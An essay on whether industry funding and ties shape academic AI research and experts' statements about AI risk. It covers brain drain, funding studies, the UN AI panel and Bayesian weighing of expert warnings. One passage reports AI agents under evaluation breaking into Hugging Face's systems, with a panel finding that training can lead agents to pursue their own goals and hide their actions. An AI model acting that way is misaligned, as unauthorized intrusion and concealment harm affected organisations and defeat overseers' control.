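Gofman and Jin found that students at universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect was largest for PhD students and for students who enrolled after the professor had left. This is most likely because they went without the professor's teaching. The finding suggests that universities lose teaching they can't easily replace, which would also affect students who meant to stay in research. It doesn't show whether the remaining academics are independent.

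Inside Higher Ed reported that Uber once hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, including its director, by doubling salaries. But not everyone accepts that there is a drain of academics to industry. Inside Higher Ed also reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, had concluded that a distorted job market is not the cause of the shortage of AI professors.

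According to Stanford HAI, the latest figures for new graduates cast doubt on the idea of an exodus to industry. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who joined companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. But the count doesn't separate permanent posts from temporary ones or show whether universities are keeping the strongest candidates. Senior academics are also still leaving. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto professor, won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

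Academics can also work for a company without leaving their university. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The share of their income from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. These figures are too low because the records omit most consulting. An author who lists only a university on a paper may therefore have a second employer.

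### Company money behind the papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Max Gnewuch and three colleagues, classified 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders they acknowledged. About 10% acknowledged industry funding, 51% public or non-profit funding, and the rest named no funder. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The researchers suspect that companies now release more work on their own websites instead of at conferences.

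The 10% figure is compatible with the Grey Hoodie survey, in which 52% of the professors whose funding was known had received company money. The survey covered whole careers, while an acknowledgement covers a single paper. If half of all professors had company grants and acknowledged them on a fifth of their papers, 10% of papers would carry an acknowledgement. A legislator judging an expert witness therefore needs the witness's career funding record, since an acknowledgement only helps a reader judge the paper it appears in. The 10% figure is a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and may not think of free computing time as funding.

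Industry-funded papers are cited more, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. The paper's better-known comparison, that 12% of industry-funded papers are highly cited and only 4% of those with other funding, is unsound. It divides each group's h-index by its number of papers. Industry's h-index was 570, meaning that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, while the other funders' was 893. A paper with other funding therefore needed at least 893 citations to count as highly cited, but an industry-funded paper needed only 570.

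The charge that industry-funded research is insular is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but the tendency to cite within the group was stronger both among papers with public or non-profit funding and among papers with no funding.

### What universities get in return

Much academic AI research relies on technology that companies built and gave away. Ahmed and colleagues list Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, which are programming tools, along with downloadable models and specialised chips. They add that AI has no clear division between basic research in universities and applied work in companies. Google's transformer, for example, went into products almost at once. Working with a company may therefore bring an academic closer to important scientific problems as well as commercial ones.

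Companies also supply money that public funders might not replace. A Google spokesman, quoted some years ago in a report that the Michael Dukakis Institute republished, said the company had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005. He also said that many professors it hired later went back to their universities. The census data give this second claim some support, since only about 70% of the academics who left for industry were still there five years later. Those who return know how the companies' systems work, but they may also still own shares in the companies and feel loyal to them.

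Researchers on a company salary can still criticize the industry. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then employed by Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases.

The arrangement is weak because companies can withdraw what they give. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and the most common form of release was access through the company's own servers. Academics can query a model released this way but can't inspect its internals. For some purposes, they can use open models instead. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its training data was carefully selected. A gap in compute therefore doesn't always produce an equal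 gap in what researchers can study.

### Public compute, better posts and pay

Ahmed and colleagues want universities to have enough capacity to audit companies' AI models or build alternatives in the public interest, but they don't want to set academia's share of AI research at a particular level. To build that capacity, they favour public computing power, public datasets and better posts for leading academics.

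Canada has struggled to provide academics with enough compute. Demand for graphics chips on its national academic computing service, which is about a decade old, has grown 25-fold since 2013, and by 2023 the service could meet only a fifth of that demand. In the United States, a government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared research cloud with public datasets. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, with some of the computing time contributed by Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies.

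That is close to Whittaker's warning about public compute that leaves academics dependent on the same firms. The market gives her objection some force. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, according to Stanford HAI. But a company that rents out servers can change its terms or close an account, while a company that has sold chips to a public laboratory has little say over the research done on them. A publicly owned machine would therefore meet much of her objection about control, though the companies would still get the money.

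Better academic posts have worked in Canada, where the Canada Research Chairs Program pays salaries and research costs and has helped to attract and keep leading researchers. Matching industry's pay would be harder, because the gap at the very top is about $1.5 million a year for each person. The $1.5 billion that civilian US agencies allocated to AI in 2021 would have closed that gap for about a thousand researchers and left nothing for compute or students. The essay on Schneier on Security argues against competing on pay at all, on the grounds that teams do the most important scientific work and the companies' pursuit of individual stars threatens this way of working.

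## Do industry ties change what academics publish and say about AI risk?

Universities depend on companies for jobs, compute and some of their funding, but that doesn't prove that academics reach different conclusions as a result. Testing this requires comparing what researchers with and without industry ties say about the same question. Such a comparison produced a clear result for research on second-hand smoke.

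*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) analysed 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 reviews written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Differences in article quality, topic, year of publication and peer review did not explain the gap.

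The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. This overstates the result, because 88 is an odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of 94, or 88 after adjusting for other factors. In terms of probability, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm, which is still a very large effect. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so readers could rarely have taken it into account.

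The comparison can't show whether ties to the companies changed the reviewers' views or the companies backed people who already doubted the danger (industrial selection). But the tie predicted the conclusion either way, so a judge who had to rely on one of these reviews wouldn't have needed to know which explanation was right.

An equivalent study of AI would need many papers on one question, readers who classify the conclusions without knowing who funded the work, and a full record of the authors' ties. Neither the Grey Hoodie survey nor the study of funding acknowledgements in conference papers recorded what the researchers concluded. Anyone running an AI study would also lack the hindsight that historians of tobacco have. If academics with and without industry ties disagreed about an unresolved danger, the study would show that ties correlate with conclusions, but not which group was wrong.

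### Evidence from social media research

Research on social media offers a partial comparison, because some of the same companies are involved. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and their sister journals. They searched public records on each of the 1,210 authors for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at those companies, or collaboration with their staff. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

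At least one author had an industry tie in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers showed any link to industry. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

The 49% figure could overstate or understate conflicts of interest. It includes authors who had recently written an unrelated paper with a Google researcher, and past collaboration was the most common tie. It also includes authors who took money from one company and wrote about another's platform. Some of these people probably never thought they had a conflict of interest. But public records miss consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

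Only 21% of authors had ties, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the companies' support, measured in years. Almost everyone with six or more papers in the collection had a tie. About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by an editor who had one, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie. Rivals are a weaker check on each other's work when they have the same ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editor and referees. That estimate relies on 82 referees who agreed to be named and may not be typical.

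The study also found that papers with industry ties were over-represented in research on why users share misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines. They were under-represented in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads through it. Critics would expect this pattern, since companies presumably prefer academics to study users' mistakes rather than product design.

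The study doesn't show that the companies caused the difference. They may have steered researchers towards the topic, or funded people who were already working on it. Platforms also used to give academics broad access to their data, so researchers interested in networks may have had less need for a company partner. The study didn't compare findings within a topic, so it hasn't measured a sponsorship effect. It follows its own advice on disclosure by listing its authors' past dealings with the industry, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 on which one author was senior personnel.

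### Topics that go short of research

AI companies' own research also focuses less on problems that appear once a product is in use. One innocent explanation is that a company has to test a model before selling it. But research on problems in use can lead to lawsuits and regulation over products that are already earning money, so companies also have a motive to avoid it.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) describes the same tilt among funders outside the companies. The coalition, whose members take no money from Big Tech, says that funding is flowing to research on existential threats and on whether AI could be sentient, but becoming scarce for work on manipulation, criminal profiling, biased decisions, disinformation and job losses.

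The coalition blames donors with close connections to Silicon Valley, but it also describes US government cuts and says foundations fear that the Trump administration will target them if they support research on disinformation or discrimination. So academics may neglect a topic that companies would like them to neglect, even if no company was involved. The coalition also has a stake in its diagnosis, because it is asking for money to study these topics.

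### Which way would a captured expert lean?

A risk statement is a researcher's public claim about how dangerous AI is, which is different from a choice of topic. Companies can gain from reassuring statements, because legislators who think a product is safe have less reason to regulate it. They can also gain from alarming ones, which make the technology sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) treats warnings of existential risk as free advertising for the industry.

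If critics treat both reassurance and alarm about AI risk as signs of capture, no statement could count against the charge. They need to predict beforehand which way funding will push what academics say, and they can do this only for a particular company and a particular risk. For example, they could reasonably predict that grants from a company facing lawsuits over its chatbot make academics less likely to report that chatbots harm teenagers. It is much less obvious which way funding would push what academics say about human extinction.

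A remark made at the United Nations in September 2026 easily fits different theories about industry influence. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported on members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-expert body that the General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess AI research. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had claimed that the people building AI think it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

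The panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the founders of modern AI, also asked for more nuance. Neither works for Big Tech, so the request isn't necessarily a sign of industry influence, even if it may sound like a company employee playing down a danger. Coxon doesn't fit the simple theory that industry ties lead people to play down risk either, since he came from industry and was alarmed. He may have felt free to speak after leaving, or he may have been worried before he joined.

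A survey comparing academics' risk estimates with those of company employees would have the same problem. People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to work for an AI company, or may join one to make its systems safer, so the two groups' estimates could differ before anyone was hired. Academics are also a poor stand-in for people without industry ties, since at least 47% of the professors in the Grey Hoodie survey had such ties. It would be more informative to survey academics before and after they took a company's grant, and to compare them with similar academics who never took one.

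### Money from people who fear AI

Many researchers who study the dangers of AI take money from philanthropists who worry about those dangers. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Next Web attributes Coefficient's early start on AI safety to founders and staff who sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money can do the most good. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grant-makers, Coefficient gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The next largest funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million in 2025.

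A company may profit from a reassuring paper, while a philanthropist has no obvious way to profit from an alarming one. This difference matters less to the researcher, because either funder can decline to renew a grant. Either can also influence which views get published by choosing whom to fund, even if every author is honest.

The two kinds of money are also becoming harder to tell apart. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, will give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. An academic who takes one of its grants to study AI's dangers will have a tie to an AI company.

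### The dispute over the UN panel

Critics have made both kinds of charge against the UN panel. On 25 September 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is much less than admitting capture.

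The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has strict written rules on disclosure. The General Assembly resolution that founded it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so once appointed. It also calls for public disclosure of donations. The panel's *FAQ* adds that the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. But Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the resolution did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure, which in comparable bodies cover conflicts of interest.

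Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose much more than the public has learnt. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests, but they say this "is not evidence of capture". Secrecy alone doesn't make a scientific panel unusual. The UN's climate panel keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a committee review them, though the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

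Some ties are visible without any declaration of interests. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that LawZero raised nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. His organisation therefore depends on people worried about AI.

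These ties would favor different conclusions, so the panel's publications are a rough test of their influence. Four days before Ahmed's article, the UN Scientific Panel on AI announced its assessment of an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It said it was not predicting a severe loss of control.

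A panel protective of OpenAI because of ties to its backers would be unlikely to publish this assessment. The assessment fits the opposite charge better, that donors who fear AI encourage alarm, but it is also consistent with an unbiased panel looking at a serious incident. Tucker and colleagues complain more broadly that the July report gives catastrophic risk more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics, which would let readers judge the ranking without guessing at anyone's motives.

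### Independence without access

Academics who take no money from interested parties may still know too little to give a useful opinion. In the coalition's survey of its members, 72% of independent AI researchers named a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. They said outsiders can't inspect parts of AI systems, including the parts that make decisions. According to the coalition, governments that use these systems are often unaware of this and so can't assess the risks properly.

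The coalition also reports that large AI companies have sent aggressive subpoenas to small non-profits, and 55% of the researchers surveyed said their personal safety was getting worse. These views come from people who campaign for more access, and researchers who work happily with companies are unlikely to join the coalition. But independent researchers are as well placed as anyone to say what they have been unable to examine. Their answers suggest that experts often lack either independence or knowledge of the systems, and readers need an expert with both.

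### How to weigh a statement

Basic probability shows how much an industry tie should matter. Suppose an expert must either warn that a risk is serious or offer reassurance. After a warning, a reader should multiply the odds that the risk is serious by the probability that the expert would warn if it were serious, divided by the probability that the expert would warn if it were not. After a reassurance, the reader should do the same with the probabilities of reassurance. The probabilities in this table are invented.

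| Expert | Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | A warning multiplies the odds by | A reassurance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and well informed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Pulled towards reassurance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Pulled towards alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Independent but poorly informed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

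A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious. Reassurance from the independent, well-informed expert lowers that to about 6%. The same reassurance from the expert who leans towards giving it lowers the chance only to 12%, because this expert would often have been reassuring anyway. But a warning from this expert raises the chance to 56%, compared with 50% after a warning from the independent one. People are right to take notice when an academic with company funding says that the company's product is dangerous.

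However, the extra weight of that warning depends on the numbers. If the pull suppressed half of the independent expert's warnings, the chances of a warning would be 0.4 and 0.1, and a warning would multiply the odds by 4, as before. Reassurance would lose value in either case. The reverse applies to an expert funded by people who fear AI, whose warnings deserve less weight and whose reassurance deserves particular attention.

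Lack of access can reduce the value of an expert's opinion more than a conflict of interest does. In the table, the independent expert who knows little about the system is less useful than the informed expert with a bias towards reassurance, whatever conclusion either reaches. Ignoring everyone with an industry tie would therefore be a mistake. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities for AI experts. A study like Barnes and Bero's would help to estimate them by showing how often researchers with and without industry ties reach each conclusion.

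Readers tend to count the signatures on an open letter, which can overstate the evidence if one funder chose the signatories for their outlook. Suppose each expert has a 0.8 chance of warning if the risk is serious and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. Two independent warnings then multiply the odds that the risk is serious by 4 × 4, or 16. If the shared funder's choice means that the second expert takes the first one's side half the time whatever the evidence, the chance that both warn is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, if the risk is serious, and 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, if it isn't. The two warnings then multiply the odds by 6. Each further signatory of this kind multiplies them by 1.5 instead of 4, so ten such signatories raise the odds about 150 times, while ten experts with separate funding and separate evidence would raise them about a million times.

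Signatures from researchers who share a funder count for less as independent evidence, even if every signatory is honest. This applies equally to warnings about AI and to reassuring letters from academics with grants from the same company. People who trained together or read the same few papers will also tend to agree. Shared funders are common in AI safety. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and both also gave money to LawZero. If researchers from the two organisations signed the same warning, the second group's signatures would still add something, because its members may have examined different evidence, but they would add less than those of equally well-informed researchers whom neither funder supports.
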